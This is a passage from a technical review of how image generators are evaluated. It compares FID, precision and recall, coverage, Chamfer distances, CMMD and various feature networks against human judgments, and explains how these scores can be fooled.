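The second test uses 5,000 photographs from LAION, a collection of images from the web. Vashist and colleagues compressed each photograph with the encoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then added random noise to the compressed version and decoded it, which left the images visibly damaged. They scored the damaged images against the clean ones with k = 3, using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00 at all six noise levels, and density only fell from 1.21 to 1.18.

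However, each damaged image had its own original in the reference set. It counted as realistic if it was closer to that original than the original was to its third-nearest neighbour, which in a set of 5,000 web photographs is usually a very different picture. A real generator's outputs have no such originals in the reference set, so this design makes the failure easier to produce. The test does show that the balls are large enough to include badly damaged copies of the images at their centres. When Vashist and colleagues repeated the test with ImageNet photographs and Inception features, precision did fall, but only to 0.96, while density fell from 1.13 to 0.93.

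The third test uses real ImageNet photographs as the "generated" images and increases their number while the reference set stays at 10,000. With k = 1, recall was 0.52 with 10,000 images, 0.49 with 30,000 and 0.50 with 50,000. Vashist and colleagues regard the lack of increase as a failure, because a denser set gives every reference image a closer neighbour. They attribute it to oversized balls that already cover most of the region.

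That explanation doesn't fit a recall of 0.5, which means that half the reference images lie outside every ball. More likely, the balls shrink as the set grows, so five times as many balls, each holding about a fifth as much of the data, cover roughly the same share of it. It is also debatable whether recall should rise at all, since a generator does not get better when someone draws more images from it, and FID's dependence on sample size is usually considered a defect. The more serious problem in these numbers is that real images score only about 0.5.

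### Chamfer distance

Vashist and colleagues propose a measure that drops the balls and the yes-or-no test. For each generated point, the evaluator finds the K nearest real points and averages the distances to them. The mean over all generated points is Chamfer-Fidelity. Chamfer-Coverage is the same calculation in the other direction, from each real point to its nearest generated points. Lower is better for both. The name "Chamfer" comes from a standard measure for comparing three-dimensional shapes.

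On the line example with K = 1, the points 5, 6 and 7 are 3, 4 and 3 units from the nearest real point, so Chamfer-Fidelity is 3.33. Chamfer-Coverage is (5 + 4 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3.75. Both scores are large for data in which most neighbours are 1 unit apart, so they show the gap that precision missed. For the pentagons, the two scores are about 0.72 and 0.66 instead of 0. In the noise test on web photographs, Chamfer-Fidelity rose at every step, from 31.38 to 34.96.

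Because the score is an average over images, an evaluator can sort the images by distance and look at the worst ones. With 100,000 images per set and the features already computed, computing the score took 4 seconds, compared with 26 for FID and 52 for precision and recall.

Chamfer-Fidelity and Chamfer-Coverage are hard to interpret without a baseline. Real ImageNet images had a Chamfer-Fidelity of about 10.6 against other real images, but this value depends on the feature network and K. Chamfer-Coverage falls as the generated set grows (from 10.57 to 9.56 in the test with added real images), so the generated sets being compared need to be the same size. A generator that returns stored reference images gets a perfect Chamfer-Fidelity of 0.

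### Inside and outside a sphere

In high-dimensional spaces, precision and recall depend heavily on the direction of an error. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023), in *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, showed this with real points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 and generated points on a second sphere with the same centre but a different radius. Both scores should peak when the spheres coincide and fall as the generated sphere grows or shrinks, as they do in two dimensions.

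In many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. Two real points, each at distance 1 from the centre, are therefore about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, and each ball has a radius close to 1.41. By Pythagoras, a generated point at distance r from the centre is about √(1 + r²) from a typical real point. For r = 0.5 that distance is 1.12, well inside the balls, so a generator whose points lie halfway to the centre gets a precision near 1. For r = 1.1 it is 1.49, which is outside the balls, so a generator whose points lie 10% too far out gets a precision near 0.

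Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed prove that as the number of dimensions grows, precision tends to 1 for any smooth distribution inside the sphere and to 0 for any outside it, unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. Recall does the opposite, tending to 1 when the generated sphere is the larger one. Their proof covers only spheres, but they conjecture that the result holds more widely.

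Their test with photographs supports this. They changed the contrast of training images of faces and CIFAR-10 objects by a fixed factor and scored the results against unaltered test images. Washed-out images, with contrast at 0.4 times the original, had higher precision than images with normal contrast. Overexposed images, with doubled contrast, had higher recall than the washed-out ones, though both sets contained the same variety of subjects.

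Coverage has the opposite bias to recall, saturating when the generated points lie inside the real ones. This probably explains a result in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023), where coverage stayed at 1 while the generated distribution became steadily more diverse, then dropped to 0 once the distribution spread too far. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed pair metrics with opposite biases so that the biases cancel. Their symmetric recall is the smaller of recall and coverage. Their symmetric precision is the smaller of precision and the share of generated points whose own ball contains a real point.

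Both symmetric scores are 0 on the line example, which is right, and 1 on the pentagons. When Vashist and colleagues added more real images, symmetric precision fell from 0.50 to 0.17, because the balls around the generated points shrank while the number of reference images stayed the same. The remedy therefore works only when the two sets are the same size.

When the dimension is high enough, both Chamfer scores can also be better for a generator that produces a single point than for a perfect one. If the real points lie on a unit sphere, a generator that always produces the centre is at distance 1 from every real point, while a perfect generator's points are almost 1.41 from their nearest real neighbours. Real features don't lie on a perfect sphere, so it is hard to know how often this matters, but a Chamfer score better than that of held-out real images should be a warning.

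### Wrong proportions

Precision and recall depend on where samples can occur and hardly at all on how often they occur there. Vashist and colleagues split the 1,000 ImageNet classes into groups of 100 and 900, then raised the smaller group's share of the photographs standing in for generated images from 10% to 90%. Although this made the set much less balanced, recall rose slightly, from 0.711 to 0.740, while FID rose from 0.76 to 26.64. When Naeem and colleagues increased the share of zeros in a set of handwritten digits, recall likewise did not fall until zeros made up more than 90% of the set, whereas coverage fell gradually.

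Exact copies can reduce recall to zero. In a set of 50,000 images made up of five copies each of 10,000 photographs, the three nearest neighbours of every image are copies of it. All the balls then have radius zero, and recall was 0.000. With 20,000 different photographs, recall was 0.492.

Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) argue in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* that the problem is the quantity these scores estimate. In theory, precision is the share of the generated distribution that falls where the real distribution can produce samples. A Gaussian can produce any value, however unlikely, so any two Gaussians have a theoretical precision of 1 no matter how far apart they are. Theoretical precision is also 1 in one of their examples, where the real data is pure image noise and the generator produces a single photograph of a dog with a little noise added.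 In practice, the score does fall as two Gaussians move apart, but only because the balls don't extend beyond the region sampled.

They recommend going back to the full curve of Sajjadi and colleagues. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of the real and generated data, each λ > 0 gives one point on the curve:

precision(λ) = ∫ min( λ p(x), q(x) ) dx and recall(λ) = precision(λ) / λ.

Suppose the real data has equal numbers of dogs and cats, and a generator models each animal perfectly but makes three dogs for every cat. Precision is 1 for very large λ, and recall is 1 for very small λ. The single scores estimate these two values. At λ = 1, precision and recall both equal min(0.5, 0.75) + min(0.5, 0.25) = 0.75, so the middle of the curve shows that the proportions are wrong.

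The precision-recall curve is hard to estimate. Under smoothness assumptions, Sykes and colleagues derive an error bound for one estimator that shrinks as N^(−1/(2+d)) for N samples in d dimensions. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples in two dimensions and 2⁶⁶ times as many in 64, so the bound is of very little use for high-dimensional image features.

### The sanity-check study

Papers that report a flaw tend to fix that flaw and test little else. Räisä and colleagues collected the known failure cases, added some of their own and applied all 14 checks to six pairs of measures. Their six starting requirements are that a measure should serve a clear purpose, have few settings, work with the amount of data available, have clear lower and upper bounds, ignore irrelevant changes such as a change of units, and be quick to compute.

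A program checks whether each measure passes. In the simplest check, the real and generated sets both come from Gaussians, and the generated mean moves from far below the real mean to far above it. The measure's average score over ten repetitions must peak where the means are equal and be at least 0.2 higher there than at either end. A stricter criterion requires a score within 0.05 of 1 at the peak and within 0.05 of 0 at the ends. The measure has to pass with 1, 8 and 64 variables.

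Many of the checks test more than one requirement, so each measure has 30 results. These are the totals from the score tables for four of the six pairs. The probabilistic versions replace the yes-or-no test with a probability that falls with distance.

| Measure | General behaviour (of 14) | Correct values in extreme cases (of 13) | All results (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 8 | 2 | 11 |
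| Density | 8 | 8 | 18 |
| Symmetric precision | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Probabilistic precision | 9 | 2 | 13 |
| Recall | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| Symmetric recall | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Probabilistic recall | 7 | 2 | 10 |

The remaining four measures each passed between 9 and 13 checks. These totals are a crude summary because they count irrelevant and vital checks equally, and Räisä and colleagues do not name a best measure. Density passed the most checks, but in some it reached values of around 200, where a perfect match gives 1.

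Every measure failed the check that is most worrying for dependence and object structure. The real data consists of up to about 1,000 independent standard Gaussian variables. The generated data is the same except that one variable has a mean of 6 instead of 0, so the two sets barely overlap in that variable. With 1,000 matching variables, two real points are typically √2002 ≈ 44.7 apart, and a real and a generated point are typically √2038 ≈ 45.1 apart, so even this very large error barely changes the distances. A feature that encoded the number of legs could be hidden among 2,048 others in the same way. The exact Fréchet distance here would be 36 regardless of the number of matching variables, so FID has an advantage in this case, at least with enough data.

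No measure passed another check, in which the two sets fill cubes that share 20% of their volume, so the scores should be near 0.2. In 64 dimensions, the cubes must overlap along 97.5% of each side to share that much volume, which puts the points so close together that nearest neighbours barely distinguish the two sets. Every measure also failed to separate whole numbers from continuous ones, mostly when the rounding was very fine.

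Räisä and colleagues defend artificial data against the objection that it is unrealistic, because it isolates one property at a time and makes the right answer known. They add that a measure that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones. They also argue that even if a particular check is flawed or irrelevant, every measure fails so many checks that removing a few would not make it adequate. They agree that an imperfect measure can be useful, but say users have to know its flaws because real data may contain several of the failure cases at once.

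The second reply convincingly supports their claim that all current measures are flawed. The first is weaker, because the checks don't measure how often each failure occurs with real images. The totals also exaggerate the problem for someone who only wants to compare two generators. Precision fails 11 of the 13 checks on extreme values, often because a perfect match scores well below 1. Comparing real data with real data reveals that offset, but does not help with the single wrong variable.

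### Where the pair still works

Precision and recall still show well when a generator produces cleaner but less varied images. Truncation does this on purpose by restricting the generator's random input to values near the average, which gives more typical pictures. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues varied the truncation of a StyleGAN face generator. With full truncation, precision was high and recall was zero, and as they relaxed it, precision fell and recall rose. With the earlier versions of precision and recall from Sajjadi and colleagues, both scores rose as truncation was relaxed, which wrongly suggested that truncated faces were less realistic.

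FID can fail to reveal a lack of variety in generated images when the real images vary little. For BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found FIDs of 40.2 for broccoli and 46.4 for lemons, much better than the 100.4 for trumpets. Yet recall was very low for broccoli and lemons and clearly higher for trumpets. Pictures of lemons are rather alike, so missing much of their variation raises FID only slightly.

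Precision and recall can also show how a change to a model affects its output. Removing a StyleGAN layer meant to increase variety raised the best FID from 4.43 to 8.58. Precision and recall showed that the samples had become less varied, since precision had gone up.

The same holds when whole classes are missing. Vashist and colleagues reduced the number of ImageNet classes in a set of real photographs from 1,000 to 500, 250 and 100, keeping the set at 50,000 images. Recall fell from 0.711 to 0.558, 0.454 and 0.362, while precision stayed at about 0.75. FID rose from 0.76 to 35.46, but poor image quality could equally have caused that rise, so FID alone would not have identified the missing classes.

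## Choosing the feature network: how distorted shapes go unnoticed

FID, precision and recall can only detect differences that the feature network encodes. If a normal cat and a five-legged cat have the same feature vector, swapping one for the other changes none of the scores, and a larger sample or a better formula wouldn't reveal the difference.

Inception and VGG-16, the networks usually used to compute these scores, were both trained to classify ImageNet images. This training does little to preserve details that don't help separate the classes, such as whether a cat has four legs or five. Inception's last steps also discard most of the information about position. Shortly before its output, the network produces 2,048 grids of 8 by 8 numbers, each grid showing how strongly one feature is present in each part of the image. FID uses only the average of each grid, so a feature counts the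 same wherever it appears. Some information about arrangement survives because each number in a grid already depends on a large part of the image.

Keeping the positions would require far more numbers. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) point out that the feature spaces known to match human perception have about 6 million dimensions, partly because they record where each feature occurs. They doubt that anyone could compare distributions in such a space with a finite number of images.

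### Texture and shape

A classifier can recognise a cat by its outline or by its fur. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested which matters more by making the two conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the type of network that includes Inception and VGG-16, then sorted the images into 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 31.2% for GoogLeNet (a forerunner of Inception-v3), 22.1% for ResNet-50 (another common classifier) and 17.2% for VGG-16.

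The training task seems to matter more than the design of the network. Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks that could only add up evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show an outline. The correct class was still among their top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet images, so a classifier can do fairly well without learning about whole shapes. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, raised the share of its decisions based on shape from 22% to 81%.

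Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this account. They object that the repainted images also spread the misleading texture over the background, that this texture includes pieces of outline, and that people answered by clicking silhouette icons. Their own test removes one kind of information at a time and measures how much of the original accuracy remains. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing that removed texture but mostly kept edges. When they cut each image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of small parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62%.

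This changes the diagnosis but does little to defend FID. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy on images scrambled in a 3-by-3 grid, which leaves most small parts intact but rearranges the object as a whole. A network that still recognises a cat when its head is below its paws is poorly suited to checking object structure, whether it relies on texture or on local shape. This evidence is indirect, because accuracy shows what a classifier needs for its decision, and its features may contain more. Neither study tested Inception-v3.

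### Two cat generators with the same FID

*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest example of the consequences. It compares the original StyleGAN with an early training snapshot of its successor, StyleGAN2, on photographs of cats and of cars.

| Generator | FID | Precision | Recall | Perceptual path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
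| Cats, original StyleGAN | 8.53 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 924 |
| Cats, StyleGAN2 snapshot | 8.53 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 387 |
| Cars, original StyleGAN | 3.27 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 1,485 |
| Cars, StyleGAN2 snapshot | 3.27 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 437 |

The StyleGAN2 snapshot more often produces objects shaped like cats or cars. FID is the same for both generators, and precision is slightly higher for the generator with the worse shapes. The evidence about shape comes from grids of unselected samples, which anyone can inspect, not from a count by independent raters.

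Karras and colleagues blame the features rather than the formulas, because two images full of cat fur may have similar vectors even if only one contains a well-formed cat.

Perceptual path length (PPL) does separate the generators. It measures how much the picture changes when the generator's input changes slightly. StyleGAN first converts its random input into a code w of 512 numbers, then turns that code into an image g(w). To compute PPL, the evaluator

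1. draws two random codes and moves the first, w, a tiny fraction ε of the way towards the second, which gives w′;
2. generates an image from w and another from w′;
3. measures the distance d between the two images with LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look;
4. divides d by ε² and averages the result over many pairs:

PPL = average of d( g(w), g(w′) ) / ε².

The division removes the effect of the step size, because d grows with the square of the step for small changes. LPIPS also uses a network trained on ImageNet, but it compares the features of two images position by position, which FID doesn't do.

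Karras and colleagues suggest that smooth changes go with well-formed cats because of how the generator is trained. The discriminator penalises broken images, and the quickest way for the generator to improve is to stretch the region of codes that yields good ones. This would squeeze the broken images into small regions where the picture changes quickly, giving them a high PPL. When Karras and colleagues computed PPL for individual images from the original StyleGAN, the tenth with the lowest values looked much more like coherent cats than the tenth with the highest.

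PPL can't replace the other scores. A generator that draws the same cat for every code has a PPL of 0, and the calculation doesn't use real images. It also requires a generator whose code an evaluator can change in small steps. PPL isn't a neutral measure in the cat comparison either, because StyleGAN2's training includes a closely related penalty for uneven changes, so part of the gap between 924 and 387 may come from training for smoothness. On faces, the final StyleGAN2 had a better FID than the version just before it (2.84 against 3.31) but a worse PPL (145.0 against 124.5).

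Both generators are long out of date, but evaluators still compute FID with the same Inception features.

### Which parts of a face affect FID

The 2022 study by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues examined which parts of an image affect FID. Since FID is defined only for sets of images, they computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more, and measured how sensitive FID was to each cell of Inception's 8-by-8 feature maps for that image. For generated faces, the most influential areas usually lay outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception's features respond to other things in the image that match an ImageNet class, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a graduation cap. For cats, which have several ImageNet classes, the influential areas were mostly on the animal.

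If FID depends on such accidental objects, matching how often they occur should lower it even if the faces don't improve. To test this, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and adjusted a weight for each one to minimise FID. They then drew 50,000 images using these weights as probabilities, and FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78. They could see no clear difference in the images, though a real improvement of that size would be obvious, and images with large and small weights had visible flaws about equally often. When they used features from CLIP, a network that matches images to text, the Fréchet distance fell by only 4.3%. For cats, FID fell similarly, from 8.25 to 3.05. KID didn't reveal the problem, since it uses the same features as FID.

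Training can unintentionally have a similar effect to selecting images this way. In Projected FastGAN, the discriminator uses a network already trained on ImageNet, so it can pass information about ImageNet classes to the generator. On faces, Projected FastGAN scored about the same as StyleGAN2 on FID (5.28 against 5.30) and recall (0.45 against 0.46), but it produced many more distorted faces, and its Fréchet distance in CLIP features was higher (4.67 against 2.76). ProjectedGAN, which produced the bearded babies, uses the same kind of discriminator. Training a generator directly against one or several feature networks, which a later section covers, makes the problem worse.

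Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider a high FID a fairly reliable sign of failed training, and they say FID works well for following a single training run or tuning its settings. For tuning, they cite personal communication with people who had together trained more than 10,000 generative models. They see a danger in comparing different architectures or training methods, because one may happen to reproduce the irrelevant objects better.

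Kabra and Balakrishnan, in *F?D*, made 1,427 pairs of artificial faces, with the two faces in each pair differing in one property, such as whether the face had a hat. They built sets of 1,000 faces that differed only in how many had the property. With Inception features, the Fréchet distance was most sensitive to hats and barely responded to differences in chubbiness, wrinkles or frowning.

They also blurred the same region in every photograph of a set. Blurring the eyes barely changed the distance in Inception features, so a generator that always gets the eyes wrong may score almost as well as one that gets them right. A hat covers more of the picture than the eyes do, which could explain part of the difference. But size isn't the whole explanation, because blurring any region they tested, including the small ones, noticeably changed the CLIP features.

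### When distortion improves FID

FID responds to many kinds of damage, including the blur, noise and swirls in the original 2017 tests. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) confirms that FID detects blur and noise, but also reports a kind of damage that can lower the score.

"Rethinking FID" started with pictures from Muse, a text-to-image generator, and encoded them with VQGAN, a network that stores an image as a grid of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and rebuilds the picture from them. Each token was replaced with a random one with probability 0.2 before the pictures were rebuilt. The rebuilt pictures looked clearly worse, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. CMMD, the score the paper proposes, correctly got worse, rising from 0.721 to 1.190 (lower is better for both scores). FID also improved over the first few levels of damage when real photographs from COCO,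 a collection of captioned everyday scenes, were distorted.

Blur and noise produce pixel patterns that are rare in Inception's training photographs, so it is unsurprising that they change its features a lot. A random token probably becomes a patch that looks natural by itself but doesn't belong where it is. If so, random tokens mostly damage the picture's arrangement, which Inception's features represent poorly. That would explain why FID doesn't rise, but not why it falls. It may fall because the random patches make the batch more varied, which can lower FID when the real images are as mixed as those in COCO. This is a guess, though it fits the work on reference sets described below.

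Jayasumana and colleagues found the same reversal without adding damage. They compared the full version of Muse with one stopped early, which leaves the pictures less refined. Three raters judged each pair of pictures for 1,633 prompts.

| | Full Muse | Muse stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts for which raters preferred it | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| FID extrapolated to infinite sample size | 20.16 | 17.19 |
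| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

The third row rules out sample-size bias as the cause. The raters judged only image quality, whereas FID also measures variety, and the rated images came from different prompts than the COCO captions used for the scores. A small disagreement between the raters and FID would therefore prove little, but a 92.5% preference is hard to dismiss, at least for this pair of models.

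### DINOv2, CLIP and networks trained on the domain

The most common substitute for Inception is DINOv2, the network trained without labels. Using its features in the usual formula gives FD-DINOv2. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) adapted the sensitivity maps from the ImageNet-class study to several networks. The score depended mostly on a single object per picture with Inception features, but on the main objects and the overall layout with DINOv2 features, which makes DINOv2 better suited to checking object structure. ConvNeXt, a more modern classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet, had much the same weakness as Inception, so replacing Inception with a better classifier is not enough.

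FD-DINOv2 still has the weaknesses of the Fréchet formula, including its bias at finite sample sizes. Its scores also depend on which version of DINOv2 is used. *GPIC* (2026) compared three network sizes and found that versions with registers (extra inputs that absorb unusually large feature values) gave consistently lower scores than versions without them. It is not yet known whether registers make the scores agree better with human judgments. Stein and colleagues recommend ViT-L/14, while Vashist and colleagues use the larger ViT-g/14, so their scores are not directly comparable.

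CMMD changes both the features and the formula. It uses CLIP, which learned from 400 million images with captions, and replaces the Fréchet distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD starts from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two points:

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / 2σ² ).

The similarity is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls. If x and x′ are independent real samples and y and y′ independent generated ones, then

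MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is 0. With this kernel, the result is above 0 whenever the distributions differ. Jayasumana and colleagues set σ to 10 and multiply the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read.

MMD detects a difference that the Fréchet distance misses in the earlier example, where the generator outputs only −1 and +1 but the real data follows a standard normal distribution. The Fréchet distance there is 0. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.577 between two real points, 0.568 between two generated points and 0.551 between a real and a generated point, so MMD² is 0.577 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.551 ≈ 0.04. CMMD also has an unbiased estimator and needs fewer images than FID. In a test with Stable Diffusion, FID needed more than 20,000 images to give stable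 values, while CMMD was consistent even with small sets.

The formula can't restore what CLIP leaves out. Stein and colleagues found that CLIP concentrates on the few main objects in a picture, and they suspect this is because captions rarely describe texture or fine detail. They also found that the large CLIP network agreed with human raters much better than the small one used in several earlier studies. For medical images, *M3-Score* argues that CLIP lacks the necessary knowledge of anatomy and disease. A later section covers networks made for such images.

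A network trained on the same kind of images as the generator can have new gaps in what it detects, as Kabra and Balakrishnan found with faces. A network trained to classify age, race and gender was very sensitive to hair length, probably because hair length goes with perceived gender, but failed to capture blurred eyes, noses and mouths. A network trained on face photographs without labels also missed this blurring. A face-recognition network captured it but gave less weight to hair, which makes sense because it has to recognise people after a haircut. Of the six networks tested, only CLIP responded to every property and every region. An evaluator with a specialised network can run the same kind of test by damaging the parts that matter in real images and checking whether the score gets worse.

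The generator and the score should also not share a feature network. SeFi-Image, for example, generates pictures in a space built on DINOv2 features, so *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) treats CMMD as the more independent check on the model's output. The choice of score made little difference there, since the proposed method had the best FD-DINOv2 in all nine settings and the best CMMD in eight.

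### Agreement with human raters

Stein and colleagues ran what was then the largest human study of generated images. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 judgements on images from 41 generators, covering four data sets. Each participant saw one image at a time and decided whether it was real or generated. The human error rate, which is the share of wrong answers, measures realism because people make more mistakes when generated images are convincing.

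Diffusion models produced the most realistic images on three of the four data sets and tied with other types of model on faces, but FID often ranked GANs above them. Stein and colleagues checked whether the GANs scored better because their images were more varied. On ImageNet, GigaGAN's images were less varied than those of most of the diffusion models, yet it had a better FID, so variety doesn't explain the ranking. FD-DINOv2 matched human judgments much better than FID did, though it gives more weight to realism than to variety. For example, the diffusion model DiT still got a very good FD-DINOv2 score when strong guidance had made its images noticeably more alike.

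*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (Ristori, Bindini and colleagues, 2026) compares more scores on the same benchmark. The table gives the correlation between each score and the human error rate. Lower scores are better for all four, so perfect agreement would be close to −1.

| Data set | FID | FD-DINOv2 | CMMD | Saliency-accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
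| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | −0.96 | −0.98 | −0.96 | −0.77 |
| ImageNet | 0.37 | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.69 |
| LSUN Bedroom | −0.15 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.96 |
| FFHQ (faces) | −0.61 | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.90 |

On ImageNet and bedrooms, replacing FID with FD-DINOv2 or CMMD clearly helps. On faces it doesn't, and FID has a slightly stronger correlation than either. But with only 7 to 13 generators per data set, a correlation weaker than about 0.55 to 0.75 could easily be chance, so the face results don't show which of the three is best. Precision does worse, even with DINOv2 features. Its correlation with the error rate, where +1 would be perfect agreement, is 0.74 on ImageNet, 0.49 on bedrooms, −0.08 on faces and −0.71 on CIFAR-10.

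Ristori and colleagues think that general-purpose features are unsuited to detecting flaws. Networks such as DINOv2 learn to ignore small changes that don't alter a picture's subject, such as a slightly bent outline or an odd patch of skin. Their saliency-accuracy score avoids pretrained features. For each generator, they train a small classifier to distinguish generated images from real ones, then combine the classifier's accuracy with a measure of how strongly individual pixels influence its decisions.

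It is the only score in the table with a statistically significant correlation on all four data sets. But its formula contains constants that Ristori and colleagues chose, including a different scaling for CIFAR-10, and they tested it only on generators from 2023 or earlier. It needs to be tested on newer generators before anyone relies on it.

FID did better in a smaller study. Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FID*, showed 20 people 720 real faces and 720 generated ones, each for about a third of a second. The generated faces came from 24 snapshots of one GAN in training, with FIDs from 20.84 down to 4.68. As FID fell, people mistook the generated faces for real ones more often. This matches the earlier advice that FID works for following a single training run.

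Nierula and colleagues also report that FID does not detect badly drawn glasses and unnatural skin. They base this on single pictures that people found much more or less convincing than expected from the snapshot's FID. But all 30 pictures from a snapshot share one FID, so some are bound to be better or worse than expected from that score. The examples show which flaws people notice, but to show that FID misses them, someone would have to compare FID between whole batches with well-drawn and badly drawn glasses.

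### How the reference set changes the result

The choice of real images still affects the comparison, even with a better feature network. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* raised the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 15 to 50, which generally improves the pictures. FID fell, as it should, on two sets of faces, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, but it rose on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, which contain many kinds of scenes and objects.

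The paper describes each reference set with two numbers. Density reflects how close each real image is to its 80th nearest neighbour in feature space. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the features spread:

effective rank = exp( −Σ pₖ log pₖ ),

where pₖ is the spread along the k-th principal direction as a share of the total. Features spread equally over three directions have an effective rank of 3. With Inception features, it is 1,243 for FFHQ and 1,431 for ImageNet.

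Density accounted for 71% of the differences between data sets in how FID changed with the number of steps, and effective rank accounted for 66%. With DINOv2 features, they accounted for 83% and 84%, so changing the feature network didn't remove the effect. KID showed the same pattern. These percentages come from only six reference sets and one old generator. The fit also isn't perfect, since MJHQ-30K, a set of images from the generator Midjourney, is less dense than COCO or ImageNet, yet its trend lay between their trends and the trend for the faces.

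The paper recommends using FID with concentrated reference sets such as FFHQ, and reporting density and effective rank alongside FID for mixed sets. For faces, that advice conflicts with the ImageNet-class study, in which FID on FFHQ depended largely on what surrounded the face. Even if FFHQ is a good reference set for choosing the number of denoising steps, its FID may not be a good test of whether the eyes are in the right place.

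## Comparing models whose FID is already better than that of real images

ImageNet includes 50,000 validation photographs, which generators normally don't train on. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, scored these photographs against the training set and got a FID of 1.68. Several recent generators got lower, and therefore better, scores in the same evaluation, including BAR-L at 1.01 and RAE-XL at 1.16. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the generated images are closer to the training set than the real validation photographs are.

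People can still tell generated images from real ones. Yang and colleagues showed 17 participants pairs of grids, each with nine images of the same ImageNet class, and asked which grid had the higher visual fidelity. The participants preferred real photographs to the images from each of the three generators, including one with a FID of 0.77.

Classifiers can also distinguish real images from generated ones, at least for other generators. In *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to separate real images from the output of StyleGAN2, Midjourney and others. Accuracy on faces was close to 100%. It stayed high when they shrank the images to 16 by 16 pixels, and fell to about chance only at 4 by 4. The networks could still separate the images when they were reduced to edge maps, so the difference isn't confined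 to fine pixel patterns. But this test is very strict, since the same kind of classifier distinguished handwritten digits from very slightly blurred copies more than 90% of the time. The preference study is better evidence that the remaining differences matter to a viewer.

### How photographs can lose

Part of the 1.68 is sampling error. Vashist and colleagues got a FID of 0.85 with 50,000 real training images, so a perfect generator would score about the same. The other half of the validation images' score presumably comes from small differences between the two collections of photographs, or from differences in how the two research groups processed them. A generator has an advantage over the validation images because it learned from the reference images.

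Yang and colleagues scored 50,000 images per model and Vashist and colleagues scored 100,000, so comparing their results gives a rough estimate of how much of each FID is sampling error. If the error halves when the number of images doubles, the FID without it is twice the 100,000-image score minus the 50,000-image score. The first three models in the table are pMF-H and iMF-XL, which generate an image in a single pass through the network, and JiT-H, which refines it over many passes. The suffixes H and XL indicate model size.

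| Images | FID with 50,000 (Yang and colleagues) | FID with 100,000 (Vashist and colleagues) | Estimate without sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H | 2.29 | 1.97 | 1.65 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 | 1.65 | 1.33 |
| iMF-XL | 1.82 | 1.48 | 1.14 |
| pMF-H after training on Inception features | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

The last model's FID is close to zero because its Inception features have nearly the same mean and covariance as those of the training set. A set of images can match these statistics without looking like photographs.

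### Fréchet distance as a training loss

That model got its score by training on the Fréchet distance itself. Every step of the calculation is differentiable, so a generator can in principle be trained to lower its own FID. The obstacle is sample size, because estimating a covariance matrix for 2,048 features takes far more than 2,048 images, and a training batch here holds only 1,024. Computing gradients through 50,000 images at every step would require too much computation.

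Yang and colleagues solve this by using many images for the statistics and only the current batch for the gradients. One version keeps a queue of features from recently generated images. At each step the new batch replaces the oldest features, and the program computes the Fréchet distance from the whole queue but treats the stored features as constants.

The other version stores no individual features. It keeps moving averages of the mean feature vector μ and of the second moment M, which is the average product of every pair of features:

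μ_new = β μ_old + (1 − β) μ_batch

M_new = β M_old + (1 − β) M_batch

C = M_new − μ_new μ_newᵀ.

C is the covariance matrix in the usual formula. With β = 0.999, each new batch has a weight of one thousandth, and old batches fade out over a few thousand steps. The real photographs are used only to compute a mean and covariance beforehand, so the generator trains without any further real images.

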